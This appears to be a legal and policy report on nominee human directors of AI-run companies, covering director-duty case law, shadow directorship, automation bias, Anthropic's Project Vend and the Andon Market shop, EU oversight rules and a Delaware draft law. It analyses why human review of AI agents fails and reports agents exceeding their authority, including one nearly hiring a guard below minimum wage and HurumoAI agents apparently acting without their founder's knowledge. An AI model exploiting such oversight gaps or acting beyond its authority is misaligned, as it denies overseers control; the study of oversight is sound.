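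In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, a large Australian property group, had approved accounts that wrongly showed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on their finance staff and a major accounting firm. The Federal Court of Australia held that they had breached their duties, because each director had to read the accounts and compare them with what he already knew about the group's debts. The penalties were mild. The court fined the chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former finance chief from managing companies for two years, but imposed no fine or ban on the non-executive directors.

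### The directors who lost and then won

The *Weavering* case comes closest to Mr Marsh's position. Magnus Peterson ran a Cayman Islands investment fund from London through a management company. The fund's only directors were his younger brother Stefan and his stepfather Hans Ekstrom, a retired banker who was about 79 when he took the post. Neither was paid.

From 2005 the fund recorded growing profits on interest-rate swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange fixed and variable interest payments. The swaps were fictitious, and the other party was Weavering Capital Fund, a company with almost no assets that Magnus Peterson had once used for his investment business. By the end of 2008 the fund valued the swaps at $626.6 million. Mr Ekstrom was a director of Weavering Capital Fund throughout, and Stefan Peterson had been one until 2006, but both believed it was dormant.

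In 2003, the directors of the Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund resolved to meet every quarter and check that the manager was obeying the fund's investment limits, one of which allowed no more than 20% of its assets to depend on any one counterparty. The minutes of later meetings followed a template and almost always recorded that the directors had "noted" compliance. In *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2011), Mr Justice Jones of the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands found that Magnus Peterson had produced these minutes, probably before the meetings took place, and that the directors signed whatever he gave them.

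In November 2008 the fund's administrator, an independent firm that kept its accounts, sent the directors a seven-page report. For the first time, a line on the last page named Weavering Capital Fund as the counterparty, but neither director noticed it. Over the following months the fund paid withdrawing investors about $141.6 million, at least $111 million more than their shares were worth. The trial judge ordered each director to pay $111 million.

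The Court of Appeal overturned that order in 2015, although it agreed that both men had breached their duty of care. The administrator would report any breach of the investment limits on the last page of the report. Anyone checking there for a breach would have seen the line about the swaps an inch above. Mr Ekstrom admitted that he should have read the whole report.

The directors escaped liability because Article 182 of the fund's constitution limited it to losses caused by their own "wilful neglect or default". The court applied a test from a 1925 English case, under which directors are guilty of wilful neglect if they know they are breaching their duty and intend to, or are reckless about whether they are breaching it, but not if they are merely careless, even grossly so.

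The fund's liquidators had based their claim on the missed line in the November report, so they had to prove that each man had chosen not to read the report properly, knowing this was wrong. Both said they had simply missed the line, and the liquidators' lawyer did not challenge that evidence in cross-examination. The trial judge had inferred from six years of passivity that they never meant to do the job. The appeal judges thought the same facts could equally show incompetence or a mistaken belief about how little the job required.

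The trial judge had also relied on minutes of two meetings that never took place. Mr Ekstrom signed the minutes on 23 December, but he wrote "23/12" beside the false dates, and the appeal judges saw them as a clumsy record of a meeting that day rather than an attempt to deceive.

The liquidators argued in the alternative that the directors had been reckless. They said it would be odd to punish someone who suspected that he might be failing in his duty but excuse someone who never thought about his duties. The court rejected this and held that a director is reckless only if he at least suspects that he may be in breach. The liquidators' objection seems right as a matter of policy, because under a clause like Article 182 a straw director who never thinks about his duties is safer than one who worries about them and does nothing.

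Collas Crill's *Cayman Islands Court of Appeal untangles directors in the case of Weavering* reports that the local regulator has since given some of the trial judge's points regulatory force. A British company could not protect Mr Marsh with a clause like Article 182, because section 232 of the Companies Act voids any provision that excuses a director from liability for negligence or breach of duty. The investor could still promise to pay his damages herself. Delaware, by contrast, lets a corporation's founding document free directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

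### Relying on an AI agent

These cases are about directors who relied on people, so applying them to software takes some inference. Parker's second rule lets directors trust those below them in the management chain, but an AI agent is legally a tool. If a court treated Pellworth's agent as a delegate, Mr Marsh could trust it within reason but would have to supervise it. Its purchases might count as his own decisions if the court treated it as a tool. Under section 174, the court would ask in either case whether he took reasonable care in using the agent, so the distinction may matter less than it seems.

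A director deciding whether to trust a manager can interview her, check her references and expect her to fear dismissal. With an AI agent, he would have to rely on its performance in tests and in use, and on the limits the company has put on its actions.

The law probably does not require Mr Marsh to know how the agent's model works or to check each of its 2,000 daily decisions. The *Weavering* judges did not expect the directors to supervise individual trades, which the trial judge said they lacked the skills to do. He did expect them to review the results and make sure somebody competent was checking compliance with the limits. They could have given that task to a named person at the administrator or the management company and relied on that person's answer.

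By the same reasoning, Mr Marsh should know what Pellworth sells and which products could hurt people. He should know what the agent may do without permission, how it is likely to go wrong, and how to stop it. He also needs information that does not come from the agent. In *Weavering* the administrator's reports were the only regular check on compliance that did not depend on Magnus Peterson, and the directors breached their duty by failing to read them. At Pellworth the agent writes every document Mr Marsh sees. He could ask the bank to send him statements directly, and have customers' safety complaints copied to an address he reads.

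Suppose Pellworth has a rule against selling electrical goods without a safety certificate. Every quarter the agent prepares a minute in which the director notes that the rule has been followed, and attaches a list of suppliers. On the last page, the heater manufacturer's certificate is marked "pending". If Mr Marsh signs the minute without reading the list, he makes the same mistake as Mr Ekstrom. If he reads the list and orders the agent to stop selling the heaters until the certificate arrives, he has done what section 174 requires here, even if he never looks at the prices of saucepans.

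The Court of Appeal judged the *Weavering* directors by the checks they had promised in 2003. A director who sets no limits for an AI agent gives a court less to judge him by, but failing to supervise at all would itself breach the rule in *Barings*.

A claimant would also have to prove that better supervision would have prevented the loss. In *Lexi* the trial judge, Mr Justice Briggs, said that a court must build a "necessarily hypothetical edifice" to work out what would probably have happened if the directors had done their duty. This requirement may help straw directors of AI-run companies, because it is harder to prove that a failure to supervise caused a loss when the agent is hard to supervise. If a diligent director would also have missed the heater among thousands of products, Mr Marsh's idleness did not cause the fire. Good records would help the claimant, for example if they showed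 that a customer reported smoke three weeks before the fire and nobody read the message.

Approving a dividend is riskier for a director than signing some other documents. A company may pay dividends only out of profits, and in *Holland* Lord Hope thought the better view was that a director who causes an unlawful dividend is strictly liable for it, although the UK Supreme Court did not need to decide the point. On that view, if Pellworth's agent prepared a £40,000 dividend when the company had no profits, and Mr Marsh authorised it, a liquidator could demand the £40,000 from him without proving that he had been careless. A court can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but Mr Marsh would struggle to show that he acted reasonably if he had not looked at the accounts.

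Jain reports in Bar and Bench that under the new Regulation 16C, India's securities regulator holds the firms it supervises "solely responsible" for the output of any AI tool they use, including one bought from a supplier. The regulation applies to firms, not to individual directors. Jain would go further and read a duty of "algorithmic oversight" into Indian directors' existing duties. A director who relied on an AI system's analysis would have to show a reasonable understanding of the system's limitations and how it can fail. *Barings* already implies something close to this, but a written rule would be easier for directors to follow and for courts to apply.

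The law might also come to criticise directors for ignoring AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions*, Zhao proposes requiring boards to use AI to suggest options and then disclose how they responded. The aim is to make boards better informed, but the disclosures would also be useful evidence about straw directors. A board that had accepted every suggestion for five years would have to disclose that. This would not prove a breach, since the suggestions might all have been good, but it would give a creditor or regulator reason to ask what the directors had read before accepting them.

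### Who is the shadow director?

A director who always does as he is told is usually taking instructions from a shadow director. Pellworth's agent cannot be a shadow director because it is not a legal person, but the people who deploy it could be, and so could any company they deploy it through.

Indian law can hold such people liable fairly easily, because it extends liability for a company's defaults to anyone on whose "advice, directions or instructions" the board is accustomed to act. Jain argues that if a board habitually follows an AI system, this liability falls on whoever configured the system, deployed it or habitually deferred to it. Those who deferred to it will mostly be directors, who are already answerable, so the argument matters more for someone like Pellworth's investor, who configured the agent but holds no office.

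The British definition of a shadow director omits "advice" and expressly protects professional advisers. The investor arguably meets it because Mr Marsh does what the agent proposes, and the agent's proposals follow from her instructions. But she gave those instructions only once, to software, and never mentioned heaters. The definition also requires the directors to be "accustomed" to act on a person's instructions, which suggests repeated behaviour. On these facts, she would probably have the stronger argument.

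If she rewrote the agent's instructions every Monday and Mr Marsh signed the resulting documents every Tuesday, the case against her would be much stronger. It should not matter that software drafted the documents. Lord Walker noted in *Holland* that later judges had rejected the idea that a shadow director must hide, and had described the law's purpose as identifying people with "real influence" over a company's affairs. Fieldfisher's *What is a de facto director* suggests that shadow directorships may arise more easily now that every company needs an individual director, because that individual may get used to following someone else's instructions.

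The risk of becoming a shadow director gives owners a bad incentive to leave their software agents unsupervised. An investor who watches her agent closely and keeps correcting it takes on that risk, while one who starts it and then leaves it alone probably does not.

The investor might instead be a de facto director, because she has done work that only a director can properly do. A board normally decides what a company is for and how much it may spend without permission, and at Pellworth she decided both by writing the agent's instructions. New Law Journal's *Re Mumtaz Properties Ltd* (2011) reports that the Court of Appeal in that case considered all the relevant factors and explained that liability falls on people who were in a position to protect creditors. The investor fits that description better than most shareholders because she could have switched the agent off at any time.

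But she is also entitled to act as an owner. In the 1996 case about the computer consultant, the judge said that a person whose acts could equally belong to another role, such as shareholder, gets the benefit of the doubt. One set of instructions at the start looks much like an owner's wishes for a new business, while regular decisions about suppliers and prices would look more like a director's work.

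### A company between the human and the decision

The investor can protect herself further by putting a company between herself and Pellworth. Suppose she is the owner and only director of Tarn Boards Ltd, which joins Pellworth's board beside Mr Marsh, as current British law allows. Acting for Tarn, she tells the agent to buy the cheapest heaters it can find.

She has now taken a real decision about Pellworth's business, but *Holland* would probably protect her, because she acted only as Tarn's director. As a director of Pellworth, Tarn would owe it duties and might have to pay damages, but the investor decides how much money Tarn has. Lord Walker feared that the ruling would help "risk-averse individuals" shield themselves from an insolvent company's creditors.

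A person who does nothing behind a corporate director is even safer. In a 2006 case that the Supreme Court discussed, a Mr Nuttall owned and was the only director of a company that was itself a director of a second company. The government argued that he was a de facto director of the second company because he had the power to run it. The judge disagreed, since neither Mr Nuttall nor his company had done anything in that role. If he had been appointed to the second company's board in his own name, his passivity would have counted against him.

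The protection also applies when the company giving instructions has no formal seat on the board. In *Re Hydrodam* (1994), Mr Justice Millett said that if a parent company's board had instructed a subsidiary's directors, the parent would be the shadow director, but its own directors would not be, because they had acted as its board. Similarly, a company that deploys AI agents in a hundred subsidiaries could be a shadow director of all of them without the engineers and executives who set up the agents being shadow directors of any.

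A director who deceives someone is personally liable for the lie, even when speaking for a company. But this rule is of little help to a customer who receives a false safety claim from an AI agent if no human knew about the claim.

Lord Collins noted that the law required a human director so that at least one individual could be held to account. In the arrangement with Tarn, that individual is Mr Marsh. The rule gives Pellworth's creditors somebody to sue, but Mr Marsh did not choose the heaters and has much less money than the person who did.

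### What would liability cost Mr Marsh?

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the threat of damages should worry Mr Marsh. He earns £500 a year from each of his 300 boards, or £150,000 in total, and has £200,000 in savings. Each company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a liability that would take everything he owns, and the companies' failures are independent.

His chance of getting through a year without such a liability is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so his chance of at least one is about 26%. He can lose his £200,000 only once, so his expected loss is 26% of that, or about £52,000. His fees exceed this by £98,000, so he should keep the job.

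The size of the harm makes no difference to this result. The 300 companies cause an expected £300,000 of harm a year if each failure costs other people £1 million, and £30 million if each costs £100 million. Mr Marsh's expected loss is £52,000 in both cases, because he has nothing more to lose.

The post stops being profitable for Mr Marsh when the yearly risk per company reaches about 0.46%, which gives him a 75% chance of losing his savings. A director with the same savings and only one board would stop at 0.25%, where the expected loss equals the £500 fee. Taking on more boards makes Mr Marsh willing to accept riskier companies, because each new one endangers savings he may already have lost through another. If he had less than £150,000 in savings, the year's fees would exceed anything he could lose, and no level of risk would deter him.

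It is doubtful that companies run by software fail independently. If all 300 used the same agent, one fault might ruin them together. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year that they all failed at once, and they never failed otherwise. The expected harm to outsiders would be the same as before, but Mr Marsh's expected loss would fall from £52,000 to £200.

Disqualification changes a straw director's incentives because it takes away his future income as well as his savings. When a company becomes insolvent and a court finds a director's conduct unfit, British law requires a ban of two to fifteen years. The man with more than 400 companies received a nine-year ban in 2025, and the court in *Official Receiver v Vass* banned Mr Croshaw. Breaking a ban can lead to two years in prison and personal liability for the company's debts.

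A ban would end all of Mr Marsh's British directorships at once. Two years without them would cost him £300,000 in fees, and nine years would cost £1.35 million. The table adds these sums to the loss of his savings, on the assumption that the risk is still 0.1% and that he could find no other work.

| What follows a ruinous failure | Expected cost in a year | Left from £150,000 in fees |
|---|---|---|
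| He loses his savings | £52,000 | £98,000 |
| He also receives a two-year ban | £130,000 | £20,000 |
| He also receives a nine-year ban | £402,000 | −£252,000 |
| Each failure has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a nine-year ban | £92,000 | £58,000 |

If a nine-year ban were certain, the job would be a very bad deal, but with a one-in-ten chance of the same ban it would still be profitable. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how often the authorities pursue passive directors. A ban also deters people who make a living from directorships much more than it deters a student who took £200 for a single board seat.

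## Can one person supervise a company that software runs?

Suppose the threat of a ban frightens Mr Marsh into reading documents before he signs them and trying to supervise the agents that run his companies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that his other 299 companies are much like Pellworth.

### How much attention does each decision get?

Someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks works 1,840 hours a year. If Mr Marsh divides those hours equally among 300 boards, Pellworth gets about six hours a year. Its agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, or 730,000 a year, so Mr Marsh has 0.03 seconds for each one.

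He could instead check a few decisions properly, about 74 a year at five minutes each, or roughly one in 10,000. Five minutes is not much time. In early 2022 the American health insurer Cigna listed four minutes as the time for its doctors to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they could not do a good job that quickly, according to an article republished by PNHP, an American doctors' group.

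Pellworth pays its one director, Mr Marsh, £500 a year. If he gave up his other boards and worked full time for Pellworth, he would have nine seconds for each decision. If he spent five minutes on each, he could check about 22,000 a year, or 3% of the total. Checking all of them would take 33 full-time directors.

The job is easier than these figures make it look, because most of the agent's decisions are trivial. Nobody needs to review a 10p cut in the price of a saucepan. The directors of a large human-run company don't check every decision either, but they have managers and staff below them, any of whom might notice a scorched plug and tell someone. Pellworth has nobody between the agent and Mr Marsh, so he needs a good way of choosing what to look at.

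### Sampling and spending limits

The director could check decisions at random. If a share *p* of decisions is bad and he checks *n* decisions, the chance that he checks at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for three kinds of fault over a year.

| Fault | Six hours a year (74 checks) | Full time (22,080 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all decisions are bad | 52% | Almost certain |
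| The agent orders a dangerous heater 50 times | 0.5% | 78% |
| The agent wrongly dismisses one report of smoke | 0.01% | 3% |

Random checks therefore work well for common faults. In the first case, a full-time director would come across about 220 bad decisions, enough to see a pattern. Random checks are poor at finding the rare decision that does great harm. The figures also depend on him recognising a bad decision when he sees one, and an order for 40 heaters looks much like an order for 40 kettles unless he asks for the safety certificate.

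A spending limit selects decisions for the director's review by size. Suppose the agent needs approval for any payment above £5,000 and makes two such payments a day. The director would receive 730 requests a year and need 61 hours to deal with them. A full-time director could do this easily. Mr Marsh, who has six hours a year, would have to raise the limit until only about 74 payments a year exceeded it.

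Such a limit protects Pellworth's money better than it protects other people. Forty heaters at £25 each cost only £1,000, but a single one can burn down a house, and ignoring a customer who reports smoke involves no spending.

Neither method reveals when the agent has failed to make a decision. If it never considers recalling the heaters, there is no payment to approve and no decision to sample.

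### How carefully do people check?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Both may well be true of a director of an AI-run company. Approving the heaters takes one click, while refusing them means finding another supplier. The director may also think well of AI, because people who distrust it are unlikely to apply for the job.

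Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove that users were careless.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one the tester would have seen. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

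Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so people guarding their own work might do better. However, 62% of real users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that can change or delete files.

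The quality of each check matters as much as the number of checks. If a full-time director recognised a bad heater order no more often than the testers recognised a dangerous command, his chance of catching one of the 50 orders would fall from 78% to 19%. He should do better with five minutes of thought than the testers did with a glance at a prompt, but his attention may slip over the 20,000 checks he would make in a year.

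It is hard to tell from approvals alone whether a reviewer agrees with the software or defers to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment comparing the United States Military Academy with the general public, used a design that can separate the two. Participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, and the researchers observed each decision before and after showing a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong. Mr Marsh has no record of what he thought before he saw each of the agent's proposals, so even he may not know how often they changed his mind.

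### Doctors who signed in batches

The law in many American states requires a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which is a close parallel to a human-director rule. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna computer program marked claims for rejection when the test or treatment was not on the insurer's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors met the review requirement by signing the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

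Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to reject 50. On average, Cigna's doctors still spent 40 times as long on each claim as Mr Marsh could spend on each of Pellworth's decisions.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which came from internal records.

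These doctors had medical training and the authority to refuse, but Cigna had organised their work so that signing was the easiest thing to do, without the software having to outwit them. They did not see the patient's records, and Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. They also had little chance of learning from mistakes, since the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed was a doctor himself, and an outside reviewer who read his medical record found that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

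### When does review help?

Reviewers do better in other settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who had no stake in the answer and often knew nothing about the subject. All four that found no bias tested experts on work that matched their jobs. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

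That is encouraging for a director who knows the trade. But thirteen studies are a small basis for a general rule, and the Cigna doctors were also experts doing their own jobs. Expertise seems to help only if the reviewer has the time and information to use it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes workers who had both. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they did not have to rely on the score alone. Mr Marsh, by contrast, sees only documents that the agent has written.

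What a supervisor is asked to approve also matters. Claude Code's users approved nearly every command, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Plans may simply be more likely to need changing. They also come up less often, and when the user is already thinking about what the software should do. A director might similarly learn more from a monthly list of the agent's proposed new products than from thousands of separate orders.

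Changing what the software presents can help too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested parole decisions and found that fairness explanations made human-AI decisions fairer. Another approach is selective prediction, in which a system withholds its advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on hospital clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, cases in which the clinician misses a real problem. At Pellworth, a director might assume the heaters were fine because the agent had raised no concern, when it had only withheld its advice.

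### What humans did in two AI-run shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have run small shops with AI agents in charge since 2025. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude lost money selling snacks and tungsten cubes to the company's staff. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase. The agent had better tools but no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before buying anything.

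Humans caught several mistakes. The agent was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone.

In both cases, people who happened to see the conversation stepped in before there was any purchase to approve. Many had spent months trying to trick the agent for fun, which made them unusually attentive supervisors, and few small businesses have customers who know the law on onion futures.

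Anthropic had also put a second AI agent, titled chief executive, in charge of the first. Financial decisions needed its approval, and it turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight times as many, and it raised no objection to the onion contract. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. An approval step adds little when the approver is likely to make the same mistakes, whether the approver is software or a director who knows the business only from the agent's reports.

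Andon Market, the San Francisco shop mentioned earlier, has gone further. Its agent, Luna, had $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it is stuck.

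But humans had a considerable role. NBC News reported that Andon Labs' staff opened the agent's bank and email accounts, gave it its first instructions and continued to approve significant purchases. If "dozens" means 50 a day, one full-time supervisor would have about six minutes for each decision, compared with nine seconds at Pellworth. One person could feasibly supervise a single shop of this size.

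The shop's dismissal of a worker for lateness in August 2026 shows how much the humans did. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it gave warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs then asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. Staff then checked the legal and ethical implications and carried out the dismissal.

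"We had to remind her to act," the company admitted in a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Humans had raised the question, guided the answer and approved it, although headlines credited the decision to software. The agent put its name to the decision, which is the reverse of Mr Marsh's arrangement, in which he signs decisions that an agent has made.

The case also illustrates the problem with omissions. No request for approval could have alerted Andon Labs to a policy that the agent had forgotten, so somebody had to notice that nothing was happening. Andon Labs employs the shop's workers itself, on guaranteed pay, so that no worker's livelihood depends on the agent's judgment alone. The company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, nevertheless describes safety from humans in the loop as "a mirage". That may prove right for businesses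 that make thousands of decisions a day, but in this shop the company's own staff were an important safeguard.

The shop had made no profit by August, when Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Quinn reports that Luna was still deciding on stock and prices in November. A photograph published in December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows Luna running on the much newer Claude Fable 5.2, which may be less forgetful. A better agent would need fewer reminders, but its supervisor would get less practice at noticing when it needed one.

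Someone close to a business may still not know what happens in it. The co-founder of HurumoAI was the start-up's only human and had created the AI agents that held every other job. In Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, he describes a call from his AI technology chief that implied the agents were talking without his knowledge and deciding to do things he had not told them to do.

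### Who takes the blame?

Requiring human review can do harm if people trust the review too much. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies ask of them. The policies make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, because officials can point to a human who is supposed to catch its errors. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that any human oversight works.

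The same could happen with directors. A regulator who sees Mr Marsh's name on the register may be slower to ask whether Pellworth's agent should be choosing electrical goods. But the argument is weaker for companies in one respect, because a government department can be made to justify its software before using it, while a private shop normally needs nobody's permission. Abolishing the human-director rule would not create the scrutiny Green wants, and might leave the agent with no human supervisor.

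Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned with what happens to the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers instead, by placing the blame on the nearest human, who may have had very little control.

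A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her description fairly well. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Ms Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors brought no criminal case against the company. Ms Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

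Mr Marsh is less sympathetic, because he chose to sit on 300 boards and until now has not tried to supervise any of them. Elish's idea applies better to a full-time director who checks 22,000 decisions a year and misses the one that causes a fire. The law requires only reasonable care, so she might well have a defence in court. Customers and newspapers may still blame her, and the investor who set up the agent would have an obvious interest in doing so.

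### How EU law defines oversight

European Union law tries to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person may ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

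Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. On the facts ProPublica reported, Cigna's batches would probably fail the European test.

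Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect when it is going wrong, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements go well beyond any of the human-director rules described earlier. Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful requirement, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still have only nine seconds for each decision.

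The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, they will cover only part of what an AI-run company does. The list includes hiring, managing and dismissing workers, so Andon Labs' café in Stockholm would probably need effective oversight of how its agent chooses staff, but not of how it orders rubber gloves. Pellworth's choice of heaters would normally fall outside both Article 14 and Article 22, because it is neither a listed use nor a decision about a particular person.

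Neither law sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of systems that one person may oversee. Mr Marsh could in principle oversee the AI that 300 companies use to hire staff, but each company would have to show that six hours of his time a year was effective oversight. British company law requires each company to show only that he is human and holds the office.

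## What human role do the bills on AI-run companies keep?

Lawmakers writing new rules for AI-run companies could require more than a human officeholder. Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws that would let software run a company openly, while Ohio and Missouri have bills that would bar software from holding any company office. All of these texts leave some human responsible for the software, but they give that human very different work.

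### The human in Delaware's draft

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft dated 2 June that does not yet name a sponsor. It would create a new kind of legal person, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). It would also set up a regulatory sandbox, a trial whose stated purpose is to let businesses test new uses of AI agents with limited access to the market. A committee with ten voting members, including the state's Attorney General and Chief Justice or their deputies, would choose the participants and could exempt them from particular state rules, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law.

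An AIC would have no board. Under section 81-102, its manager would be an AI agent, defined as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". The company would have exactly one member, which could be an individual or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust.

That definition suggests that many AICs would have a human owner. During the trial, however, no AIC would start with one, because the successful applicant becomes the AIC's sole member and only entities can apply under section 8005. Section 8001 provides that an individual is not an entity.

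The draft does require humans in smaller roles. An applicant must name an individual as its point of contact with the committee. Section 81-108 also requires the company to give its registered agent the name and contact details of a "member representative", an individual who acts for the member. The draft does not bar one person from filling both posts. The registered agent, which accepts legal papers for the company, must have a human officer or manager who is generally at its office during business hours, but the draft does not require this of the AIC itself.

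Other humans may be behind the member. If the member is a Delaware corporation, for example, it has human directors. But if a founder uses an LLC managed by another company, the representative might be the only human with a named role. One AIC cannot be the member of another, so a founder could not build a chain entirely out of AICs.

Under section 81-601, an AIC dissolves if it has no member, and an entity stops being the member if it dissolves or goes bankrupt. This rules out the memberless company that Bayern thinks some LLC statutes allow.

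The draft is less strict about a missing representative, and a company could apparently last longer without one than without its AI agent. The company must report a change in the representative's details within five days, but the text sets no deadline for finding a new one. If an AIC loses its AI agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days, and a court may dissolve a company that has gone that long without one.

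### What the member owes and risks

Under Section 81-405, the member owes the AIC fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. These resemble a director's duties, and a member that never checked its agent would probably breach them.

It is much less clear who would enforce them. Section 81-702 of the draft allows only the member to sue in the AIC's name, so while the company is trading, the member would have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver winding up the company might be able to bring the claim, but the draft doesn't settle this.

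The member also controls the operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which governs the member's duties. The agreement cannot excuse bad faith, intentional misconduct or wilful violations of law. Carelessness is not on the list of forbidden terms, so a member could probably use the agreement to excuse its own carelessness, much as Article 182 excused the directors in *Weavering*.

Section 81-303 protects the member from outside claimants. The member does not owe the AIC's debts just because it is the member. A claimant also cannot make the member pay by arguing that the AIC was only its instrument or agent, provided that the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. This means that the AIC must be able to pay its debts and have enough capital for its business. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its liabilities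 by more than that amount. If the AIC falls short, the claimant may make these arguments but must still prove them.

The protection has two exceptions, which apply even if the AIC is well capitalised. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of law, including a violation it should have known about. The member is also liable if it allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

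Suppose an AIC like Pellworth, whose stated purpose is selling household goods, began selling prescription medicines. A member that never looked at the product list could be liable, because it should have noticed. The second exception would not help anyone hurt by a dangerous heater, since heaters are household goods. It gives the member much more reason to watch what kind of business the agent does than how well the agent does it.

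The shield does have one advantage over British law, because it gives the member of a well-capitalised AIC no legal reason to avoid overseeing the agent. In Britain, an investor who keeps correcting her agent risks becoming a shadow director. The AIC's member could read all the company's records and change the agent's training without becoming liable for the company's debts just by being in control.

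The draft also addresses LoPucki's concern that prosecutors may be unable to prove anyone intended what the software did. Section 81-103 presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that the AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive. These presumptions would make it easier to win a case against the company. They do not extend to the member or its representative, so they would not give the court a human it could send to prison.

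### Switching off a Delaware agent

Under section 8005, an applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the trial ends, or earlier if the state withdraws permission. It must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity. The committee must consider whether the applicant understands what it is testing and has a sufficient plan to monitor and end the test.

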